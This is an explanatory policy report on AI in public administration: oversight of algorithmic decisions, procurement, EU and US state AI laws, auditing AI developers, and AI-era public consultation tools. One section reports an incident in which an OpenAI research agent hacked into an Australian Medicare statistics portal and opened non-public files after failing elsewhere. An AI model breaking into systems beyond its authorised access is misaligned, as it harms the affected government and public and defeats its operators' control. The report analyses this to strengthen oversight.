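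Working conditions probably explain part of the difference. A participant in the Avola study by de Troya and colleagues pointed out that the public register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers made decisions. Caseworkers may be short of time, and those who depart from the program's advice may have to write a justification for quality-control staff to check. Even a sceptical caseworker will often accept the advice if rejecting it takes half an hour instead of one click.

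In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by reassuring the public about faulty systems and shifting blame for mistakes to the front-line workers who failed to catch them. He proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The public would then review and approve that justification.

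Other researchers accept much of this evidence but think better design could make oversight effective. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that overseers need the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, suitable motives, and control over their own attention. Laux recommends in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) borrowing from democratic institutions, which assume that people in power will sometimes fail. An agency could have several overseers decide together, limit how long each serves, and let others review their work.

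These proposals are compatible with Green's, because an agency could adopt them and still have to prove that they work. For WISeR, CMS would have to show how often clinicians reject the AI's recommendation to refuse, and how long they spend on each recommendation. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the AI is excellent or that clinicians are inattentive, so CMS would also need to know whether the refusals were correct.

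### Values that come with the model

An agency that buys a model also gets the developer's rules, but governments can use their buying power to change those rules. In July 2025, a US executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". This gives the elected government more say over the model, but officials can interpret "neutrality" to suit their own politics.

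A more democratic alternative is to let the public help write the rules. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite experiments in which representative groups of citizens drafted principles for a model. The resulting models did about as well on safety tests as models with developer-written principles, and showed less bias. Different countries could adopt different principles.

Open-weight models would make this easier. Smaller countries could share the cost by having one capable member of a regional group adapt a model for the rest, though the group would have to agree on whose values to use.

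Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also want public bodies to use several suppliers and be able to switch between them without rebuilding their systems. Under WISeR, for example, CMS threatened to withhold payment from its Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, over its late online portal, but patients there still depended on that one company. According to EFF, Innovaccer had planned to approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

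An agency can also use several models to check one another. Suppose two models each wrongly refuse 4% of valid claims, and an official reviews every claim on which they disagree. If their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly refuse only 0.16% of valid claims. If the models shared half their mistakes, the figure would be 2%. Developers often train models in similar ways, so an agency should measure this overlap before paying for a second model.

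### Institutional Safety Levels

AI developers have adopted safety frameworks that require stronger precautions when a model reaches specified capabilities. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose Institutional Safety Levels, which would apply the same idea to public bodies. Their draft uses courts as its main example.

| Use of AI | Required safeguards |
|---|---|
| Drafting internal research memos | The starting point, with no special safeguards specified |
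| Recommending bail or sentences | Telling the people affected, keeping full reasoning records, human sign-off and a route to appeal |
| Drafting text with legal force, or enabling filing on a mass scale | An external audit or permission before use |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the triggers as capabilities, but the example depends on how a court uses AI. A court could use the same model to write a research memo and, later that day, to recommend a defendant's sentence. Testing the model would not reveal this change in use, so the court would also have to monitor what its staff ask the model to do.

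The WISeR pilot already has two of the safeguards for bail recommendations, human sign-off and a route to appeal. But the companies still have a financial interest in refusing requests, and patients can appeal only after treatment. A useful safety level would have to specify when people can appeal and how the government may pay those who make the decisions.

The draft says that technical experts should not set the thresholds alone and calls for democratic input. A legislature could decide which errors are serious enough to require safeguards, and an auditor independent of the agency and its supplier could measure those errors. The auditor could ask experienced officials to decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the original result. It could also record how long appeals take and how often the agency corrects similar cases after losing an appeal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues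 would require the safeguards even where measurement is uncertain.

Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete a questionnaire that places each automated system at one of four impact levels. The levels depend largely on how seriously and how permanently a decision could affect people rather than on how capable the AI is, which seems more practical for an agency that cannot test models itself. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. The directive shows that a government can run a tiered system, but completing a questionnaire does not show that fewer people get wrong decisions.

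### Decision records and contracts

A decision record is a durable log of what went into an official decision. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want it to include the inputs, the versions of the model and its instructions, the sources the model retrieved, the tools it used and how uncertain it was. They also want officials to be able to search records across cases. If a tribunal found that a model had misread one type of medical form, the agency could then find everyone else who had submitted that form. Robodebt's early tribunal rulings could have helped far more people if officials had been able to run such a search and had a duty to act on the results.

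A log of the model's stated reasoning is less useful, because that reasoning may not be what led to the decision. Reviewers can learn more by changing one input and running the case again. Suppose a model refuses a request for an injection, and the stated reason is that the patient has not tried enough physiotherapy. A reviewer could change the recorded physiotherapy from four weeks to twelve. If the model still refuses, something else probably affected the decision. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the reviewer should run both versions repeatedly and compare the refusal rates.

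This test is possible only if the supplier keeps the old version of the model available. An agency has the best chance of getting the supplier to agree to that before it signs the contract. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public contracts require suppliers to explain their safety restrictions and updates, keep decision logs, and let the agency move its data to a competitor. A contract could also bar a supplier from citing trade secrecy to withhold records from an appeal body, since that body could examine sensitive material in private.

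Some governments have adopted part of this. In two memoranda in April 2025, the White House budget office told US agencies to guard against depending on one supplier and to test "high-impact" AI before using it. It also called for human oversight and a way to appeal, but allowed agencies to waive some requirements. Keeping records also creates a risk of theft. A searchable archive of medical or welfare decisions would attract thieves, so an agency would have to restrict access and delete records once the time for appeals had passed.

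### The EU's high-risk duties

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, including some in courts, elections and public services. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from the same date in all three areas below.

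| Area | High-risk use | Example outside the category | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Helping a judge research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case | Purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments | 2 December 2027 |
| Elections | Systems intended to influence a vote or how people vote | Tools that only organise a campaign's logistics | 2 December 2027 |
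| Public services | Deciding who can get essential benefits, or reducing, ending or reclaiming them | Narrow procedural tasks that do not profile people | 2 December 2027 |

A later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document their systems, design them for human oversight and make them keep logs automatically. Under the Act, overseers should be aware of automation bias. Public bodies will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, assess its effect on fundamental rights, and generally keep its logs for at least six months. An appeal in a benefits dispute can easily take longer than six months. As de Troya and colleagues explain, the rights assessment used in the Netherlands serves more to help an organisation reflect than to let outside auditors check compliance.

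The duties fit benefit decisions best, because an identifiable agency uses the system on an identifiable person. In courts, they would cover a model that advises a judge, but generally not a litigant who uses a chatbot to file fifty motions. In elections, they depend on what a system is for, so they could miss a general-purpose chatbot that accidentally gives voters the wrong deadline. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in many high-risk decisions that significantly affect them.

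However, the Act's definition of AI generally excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote, so even a benefits system may fall outside the Act. Robodebt's averaging formula would probably not have counted as AI. EU data protection law would have been more relevant, because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, whether or not the program is AI. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an agency might not escape the restriction by having an official sign whatever the program recommends.

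## Can regulators check AI companies that know more than they do?

A duty to document an AI system or keep its logs protects people only if somebody outside the company can check that the company has complied. Regulators find this difficult. They learn about problems late, because a developer may use a model internally for months before anyone else sees it. They also struggle to verify what a developer tells them, because the developer holds the model and the records of its behaviour, and employs many of the people who can interpret them.

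### An AI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September. In November, a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranged them into a timeline.

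| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacks into the Medicare statistics portal. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of agent runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia, which runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public. |
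| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability, informs the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public. |

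OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and record the breach, and at least another 29 to report it. The news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. A legal deadline could have made OpenAI report sooner once it knew, and a staffed contact point would have saved a day or two, but neither would have helped before OpenAI knew about the breach. The government could also have noticed the intrusion on its own server. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's systems had not detected it.

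OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. Eight days later, a briefing for the minister reached the same conclusion and rated the breach "low impact". Services Australia did not rely entirely on OpenAI's word, because it was checking its own logs, but those logs cover only activity on its own servers. OpenAI held the records of the agent's instructions and of what the agent did on several other Australian government sites. It offered to share supporting evidence, but a company that chooses what to share can leave out something important, even by accident.

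### Licensing private regulators

A government could hire enough engineers to examine these records itself, but it would have to compete with AI companies for those engineers. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose an alternative that develops an idea from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would set the required outcomes and license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy the services of one. That regulator would turn the required outcomes into technical rules and tests, and the government would check that the regulator was achieving those outcomes.

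Private regulators would need to meet the government's targets to keep their licences, so they would compete on cost and efficiency instead of strictness. But AI companies choose their regulator, and a strict one finds more faults, each of which can delay a product. If a lenient regulator charges the same fee, the company has a reason to prefer it. The strict regulator then loses clients until it relaxes its tests or closes.

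The threat of losing its licence has to outweigh the pressure on a regulator to win clients by being lenient. Suppose leniency wins a regulator one more client, worth $2 million a year, but creates a 20% chance that it approves a model with a serious fault. If its licence is worth $50 million, the expected cost of leniency is 0.2 × q × $50 million, where q is the chance that the government discovers the fault and revokes the licence. This exceeds $2 million only if q is above 20%. To discover faults that often, the government would need some of the expertise it had hoped to get from the regulators. It would also have to be willing to close a regulator when there might be only two or three.

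How the government pays private regulators matters too. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model in which companies and regulators gradually adopt whatever behaviour benefits them most. It warns against rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe companies. Companies would adjust their behaviour to how closely regulators were checking, and regulators would have less reason to invest in better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding payment if they miss something they should have detected. This again depends on whether the government can discover what regulators missed.

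Staff can have conflicts of interest as well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says some of the necessary experts will probably come from AI companies and may have a financial stake in them. The possible remedies it lists include making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the board and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background.

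It is also hard to tell whether a regulator is preventing rare disasters, because a year without an AI catastrophe is weak evidence that it is doing its job. In Hadfield and Clark's banking example, a government could set a target for consumers' access to credit and measure whether banks met it. For AI catastrophes, the government would probably have to judge the quality of the regulator's tests, which is much harder.

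### Older evidence on private checkers

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies it rated, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged the companies, and the difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's switched.

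In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, the other two gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. This counts against relying on competition between private regulators, although the rating agencies did not have to meet government targets of the kind Hadfield and Clark want.

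Evidence from financial auditing offers some support for supervising the checkers. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but some foreign governments did not let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016) found that foreign auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to report weaknesses in a client's financial controls, or doubts that the client would survive.

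A regulator can also delegate checks to the company's own employees, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to this fault in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees whose job was to represent the regulator knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the regulator. Delegation does not always fail, since it had coexisted with very safe flying for decades, but in this case it left the regulator without information that the company had.

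The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must commission a yearly environmental audit. Normally, each factory chooses and pays its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed this for about half of 473 factories over two years. They assigned those factories auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

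Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories reduced it most.

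The trial introduced most of these changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown. Its method may also work less well for AI, because evaluators can reasonably disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, while two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. Still, the trial is strong evidence that the same profession can produce far more honest reports when audited firms no longer choose and pay their auditors.

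### The California and Illinois laws

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. An early version of one, SB 813, resembled a regulatory market. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have let private organisations certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, and to choose whichever organisation granted certificates most easily.

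The final text of California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". These organisations may take payment from the companies they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result. No developer has to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the system voluntary. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Developers therefore have less to gain from a lenient certificate than if it settled the case, but they also have less reason to get one at all.

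The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the AI controls that companies need in order to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would also have stopped them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final version does not. The auditor must give the report to the company, but the law does not require anyone to send it to the state or publish it.

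Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, the largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company may keep them on its premises and restrict note-taking.

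The law forbids financial ties between developer and auditor, and fees that depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's normal system. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The law also has no equivalent of the repeated measurements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, but the state has no clear right to see what the developer redacted.

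The scope of the audit is another weakness. Each developer writes its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. The auditor checks whether the developer has the required plan and follows it. A developer could pass with a plan that was complete but not very demanding. In a regulatory market, by contrast, the government would set the targets.

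Developers must also tell Illinois about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold. It could have counted if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe, but the published accounts do not describe this. The law therefore leaves out many of the near misses that regulators could learn most from. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue.

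### EU inspectors and evaluators inside companies

The European Union gives its regulator more direct access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

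Under this system, the Commission chooses who examines the model, which avoids the main fault of Gujarat's normal audits. The system is less useful for finding problems early, because officials must know enough to ask for the right records. The Commission does not appear to have published an evaluation or fined a developer under these powers yet.

Evaluators who work inside a company could learn about problems sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organisations, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's security reviews might have known about the Medicare breach by 12 August, but Australia would have benefited only if the evaluator had been free to report it without the company's permission. Evaluators may also become reluctant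 to criticise colleagues they see every day, and a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. A law could protect evaluators' access and their right to report, and a regulator could choose and rotate the evaluators.

Nobody has yet completed an audit under the California or Illinois laws, so there is no evidence that these audits reveal faults developers would have missed or hidden, or that developers correct what auditors find. When the first Illinois reports arrive, the state could choose and pay a second auditor to repeat part of the work without seeing the original findings. It would probably need a new law to give that auditor access. If the second auditor found many more faults, legislators would have good reason to stop developers from choosing their own auditors.

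## Can public input be redesigned without shutting people out?

People can flood an agency with submissions using AI models that comply with every rule, so better audits of AI companies would not prevent it. Agencies, courts and election offices therefore also have to decide how they take in claims and opinions. Some proposals keep the channel open to everyone but add a requirement, such as a fee or an identity check. Others replace the open channel, for example with a discussion among residents chosen by lottery.

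The South Coast air district, which received more than 20,000 suspicious emails before rejecting its heater rules, is now considering ways to screen public comments. One option, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, is human verification for every submission. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club fears that such measures will also discourage real people from commenting.

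### Fees, limits and identity checks

A fee on each comment stops people from sending large numbers of comments they care little about. At $5 each, 20,000 emails would cost $100,000. That might deter a hobbyist, but it would hardly deter an industry facing a charge of up to $500 on every gas appliance it sells. Some residents, meanwhile, would not pay even $5 to comment. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Personhood credentials* that when websites charge for accounts to keep out bots, the payments fall hardest on people with low incomes and do not deter the most profitable abuse. Federal courts have long charged filing fees, yet self-represented cases rose sharply after 2023.

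A limit on submissions per person would stop one requester from sending an office 4,000 records requests. But the office would have to know which requests come from the same person, and one person can open many email accounts. Limits can also obstruct useful work. The First Amendment Coalition, a California free-speech group, points out that reporters and researchers may use AI to send one request to many agencies and compare the answers. A limit applied separately at each agency would affect their work less. The closest equivalent in courts is the list of vexatious litigants, and nobody has shown that these lists reduce filings.

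Checking names and addresses would expose invented people, but some of the South Coast emails were sent in the names of real residents without their knowledge. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, suggests asking for a ZIP code because it takes little effort and reveals little about the commenter, but a company with a database of half a million local people could probably supply the right ZIP codes.

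Stricter identity checks create other problems. Some websites ask for a selfie with a driving licence, which AI can now fake. Such checks shut out people who have no official identity document, and Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that there are 850 million of them worldwide. Identity checks also expose people who have good reason to hide their names, such as a refinery worker who wants to describe a leak. California's law on local public meetings lets people comment under an alias.

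An agency could instead send each named person a message and count only the comments they confirm. When South Coast's staff tried something like this after the emails arrived, so few people replied that discarding unconfirmed comments would have removed almost the whole sample, genuine or not. More people would probably respond to a link that arrived as soon as they commented. The agency could measure this by asking people at a public hearing to submit comments online and counting how many confirm them.

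Automated sorting lets everyone submit a comment, but a comment the software misfiles may get no more attention than one the agency refused. A tool's accuracy can also vary between agencies. Sorting does less harm if staff use it to decide what to read first and still read a sample of the rest.

### What an AI detector would flag

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments and AI wrote 20% of them. The agency's detector catches 90% of the AI-written comments and wrongly flags 2% of the human-written ones.

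| Who wrote the comment | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI (2,000 comments) | 1,800 | 200 |
| A person (8,000 comments) | 160 | 7,840 |

About 8% of the 1,960 flagged comments come from people who wrote their own. If AI had written only 2% of the comments, the same detector would correctly flag 180 and wrongly flag 196, so just over half of its flags would be wrong. As with the program that searched voter lists, the errors add up because so many of the people checked are innocent.

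Some detectors may do better than this. Pangram flagged one of 800 court complaints filed before 2023, and at that rate only ten of the 8,000 people would be falsely accused. But comments are often shorter than complaints, and detectors are still less reliable on paraphrased text and on text by second-language writers. A detector is therefore likely to catch a larger share of the people who see no reason to hide their use of AI than of professionals who run covert campaigns.

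Even the 1,800 correct results do not show that anyone did anything wrong. A nurse who speaks little English may describe conditions on her ward in Tagalog and ask a model to translate. A man who cannot type may have a model turn his notes into paragraphs. The agency would be wrong to reject either comment, even though the detector flagged both correctly.

A campaign can send a letter written by a person in the names of 3,000 people who never agreed to it, and a detector of AI-written text will find nothing. Adler and colleagues give a similar example, in which AI-run accounts repost only what real people have written. The agency needs to know whether a real person chose to send the comment and whether its claims are true, and a detector cannot determine either.

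A detector is more useful for estimating how much AI text there is overall. Let F be the flagged share of all comments and s the share that AI really wrote. With the error rates above:

F = 0.9s + 0.02(1 − s), so s = (F − 0.02) / 0.88

If the detector flags 19.6% of the comments, the estimate of s is 20%. Officials could then avoid treating fluent writing as a sign of effort, without rejecting anybody's comment. The estimate's accuracy depends on knowing the detector's error rates, which the agency would have to measure on comments of the same kind.

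### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues base the idea on AI's inability, as they see it, to pass as a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography.

A resident first enrols with an issuer, such as a state office, by showing that she is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. She might appear in person or present a passport, which she had to appear in person to get. The issuer then puts a credential on her phone and keeps as little information about her as possible.

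When she later comments on a rule, the agency's website requires proof that she holds a credential. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that she holds a valid credential that nobody has yet used for this rule.

To let the website detect a second use, her phone can create a pseudonym by combining a secret number in the credential with the name of the website or proceeding, in a calculation that nobody can reverse. The pseudonym is always the same for this rule and different everywhere else. If she tries to comment twice, the agency sees the same pseudonym again. It cannot connect her comment with her account on a dating site, even if the agency, the dating site and the issuer compare their records.

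The credential also has to expire, or its holder has to re-authenticate periodically, so that a stolen one eventually stops working. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single organisation controls who counts as a person. Someone could then hold a credential from each issuer and, if an agency accepted four issuers, comment four times, which is still far fewer than 20,000.

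Such a system would stop a campaign from inventing thousands of people and make it harder for people an agency has banned to return under new names. It would not show that a comment was true, that its sender lived in the district, or that she wrote it herself. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out this limit of identity checks. Companies and charities also comment on rules, so the agency would need another way to accept their comments.

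Digital credentials are most likely to exclude people without identity papers, a suitable phone or confidence with technology. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a design for websites open only to verified people, excludes anyone without a digital identity wallet. A hostile government could also deny credentials to dissidents. Even in a democracy, officials might discount comments from people who chose not to get a credential. An agency could exclude fewer people by continuing to accept letters and spoken comments, though a campaign could then move to those channels.

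Some of the proposal's developers work in the industry that would benefit from it. *Personhood credentials* has employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and digital identity companies among its primary authors. OpenAI's chief executive also co-founded the company behind World ID, a credential based on eye scans. The paper discloses this connection and endorses no particular system.

### Renting out a credential

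Cryptography can show that a credential is valid, but not that its owner is the person using it. Someone can enrol honestly, unlock their phone when asked, and then let a campaign write their submissions. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to AI. Bots already get past the picture puzzles on websites by sending them to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent each.

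Idena, an online network that gave each verified person one vote and an equal claim to its rewards, had this problem. Every one to three weeks, all its members had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes, so that hardly anyone could keep more than one account. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that the test worked against bots from 2019 to 2022. But operators began paying people to take the test and hand over the secret keys to their accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts and almost half of the rewards.

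Idena had tried to prevent people from selling their accounts by locking up a fifth of each member's earnings. A seller could withdraw those earnings after the sale, which cancelled the account and left the buyer with nothing. This discouraged outright sales, but not arrangements in which the owner kept turning up for the test and was paid each time. Two of the study's three authors hold Idena's tokens, and one of them founded the network, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

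Idena paid its members, which gave the operators an income to share with them. A comment system would pay nobody, so a campaign would have to use its own money. Idena's members could earn between $2 and $14 for about half an hour's work. At $14 a person, 20,000 rented credentials would cost $280,000. A wealthy industry might be willing to pay that, but the campaign would also have to recruit 20,000 people, any of whom could tell a reporter. A credential with a strict limit on its use makes fraud more expensive and harder to hide, but doesn't prevent it. *Clear Human Web* has the same limitation, since it only makes renting cost money.

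Legislators would also have to decide what counts as renting out a credential. Most people would object if a company paid a man to let it comment in his name. If a charity sends him a letter and he submits it because he agrees with it, he is taking part in an ordinary campaign. A daughter who uses her mother's phone to submit what her mother told her to write is helping someone the system might otherwise exclude. The software could not distinguish these cases, because each would involve a valid credential.

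### California's SB 1159

California has tried to deal with the problem by defining who can take part in government. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 in February 2026, after the South Coast emails became public. The bill stated that words such as "person" and "member of the public" do not include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots. The exclusion covered the state's laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking, environmental review and coastal development.

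Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that an agency could declare a real person to be an AI and ignore them, or question people about how they had written their comments. An Assembly committee noted in its analysis that no government agency was treating AI systems as people, so it was unclear what the definition would change.

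The committee amended the bill to specify that people may use AI to help them deal with an agency, provided that the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The amendments also prohibit anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a person has contacted an agency. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records that the Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 0 and the Senate approved the final version by 37 to 0. According to GovBuddy, the governor signed it on 30 September 2026.

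The final law protects the nurse who uses a translator, which a simple ban on AI-written comments would not have done. Its ban on impersonation covers only impersonation that uses AI. A campaign that put residents' names on a letter written by a person would not break it, so the ban might not have covered the South Coast emails. The section containing the ban sets no penalty of its own.

"Ordinary participation" will also be hard to interpret. A reporter who asks 400 cities for the same record is doing something unusual and useful. An agency may answer her to avoid an argument, but a less friendly one could cite the phrase as a reason to refuse.

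The law allows agencies to check for AI with the tools that developers must provide under California's AI Transparency Act. According to the committee's analysis, these tools detect audio, images and video made by the developer's own system. They could help a council that suspects a fake speaker on a video call, but they would do little for an agency with 20,000 written comments, which is the problem that prompted the bill.

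### Choosing participants by lottery

Sortition, or choosing participants at random from the public, removes the advantage of sending more messages, because the number of messages a group sends doesn't affect who gets a seat. The organisers of a citizens' assembly usually write to thousands of households to ask who is willing to serve, then draw members by lot from the volunteers so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and often education. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question over several days and vote on recommendations.

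Most people invited through the lottery decline, so the assembly is not a truly random sample of residents. Suppose 2% of residents feel strongly about a proposal, and 15% of them accept an invitation, compared with 5% of everyone else. They will make up almost 6% of those who accept, nearly three times their share of the population. Balancing the assembly by age and region does not necessarily correct this. Organisers can reduce the bias by asking people's opinions in advance and balancing the assembly by opinion too. Paying members and providing childcare also help people take part who otherwise could not spare the time.

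An assembly is also vulnerable to AI. A hundred named members are easier to target than a million voters, and the persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that a short conversation with a chatbot could sway some of them. The organisers also choose the experts and write the briefing papers, so a biased organiser can influence the result without AI. Courts face similar problems with juries, and respond by limiting outside contact and letting both sides challenge the evidence.

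### How Polis finds agreement across groups

An online platform can admit anyone, not just the small number of people who fit in an assembly. Polis, an open-source platform that Taiwan used in 2015 to consult the public about Uber, is designed to make large numbers of participants manageable. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. They cannot reply to one another, so they have much less to gain by provoking a quarrel.

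The software turns the votes into a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It finds the voting patterns that best separate the participants and uses them to place each person on a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike are close together. It then divides the map into a few clusters. The clusters are based only on votes, so nobody has to state a party or an age.

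Polis can then look for statements that every group supports. In a simplified form, with two groups, the score is:

Score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The following invented example has 900 people in group A and 100 in group B.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ban gas heaters next year" | 95% | 10% | 86.5% | 0.095 |
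| "Help people on low incomes pay for a new heater" | 70% | 75% | 70.5% | 0.525 |

A simple count would put the ban first, but the statement that both groups support gets the higher score. Extra members in group A barely change the result if they vote like the rest of the group, so recruiting allies helps little. People instead have a reason to write statements their opponents could accept.

Fake accounts could exploit this method. If an operator created enough accounts to form a third cluster, and only 5% of them agreed with the statement about low incomes, the statement's score would fall from 0.525 to about 0.026, giving the fake group something close to a veto. A platform of this kind therefore still needs to restrict who can take part, for example by requiring a personhood credential or inviting people by lottery.

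Agreement across groups also doesn't make a decision good. Vague statements win support easily, and some questions have no answer that everyone likes. A score that rewards consensus can give a low rank to the claim of a small group whose rights the majority would prefer to ignore. Officials can use Polis to find where people agree, but they should not reject a claim because it scores low.

### The Habermas Machine

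Polis can only choose among statements that people have written. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested a system that writes new statements (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and equal discussion.

Participants first wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements the group might agree on. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used those predictions to choose one. The members criticised the chosen draft, the first model revised it, and the members rated the result. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments.

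In a direct comparison, one member of each group also wrote a statement on the group's behalf. The other members preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. They rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased, and groups tended to be less divided afterward. The revised statements also gave some weight to minority criticisms instead of only repeating the majority's view.

The researchers obtained similar results in an online assembly that matched the British population, so the findings are less likely to depend on an unusual group of participants. But the same team ran this test, on its own system. The human writers were ordinary participants rather than professional mediators, so the result does not show that the machine is better than a trained person. A 56% preference is also only slightly more than an even split.

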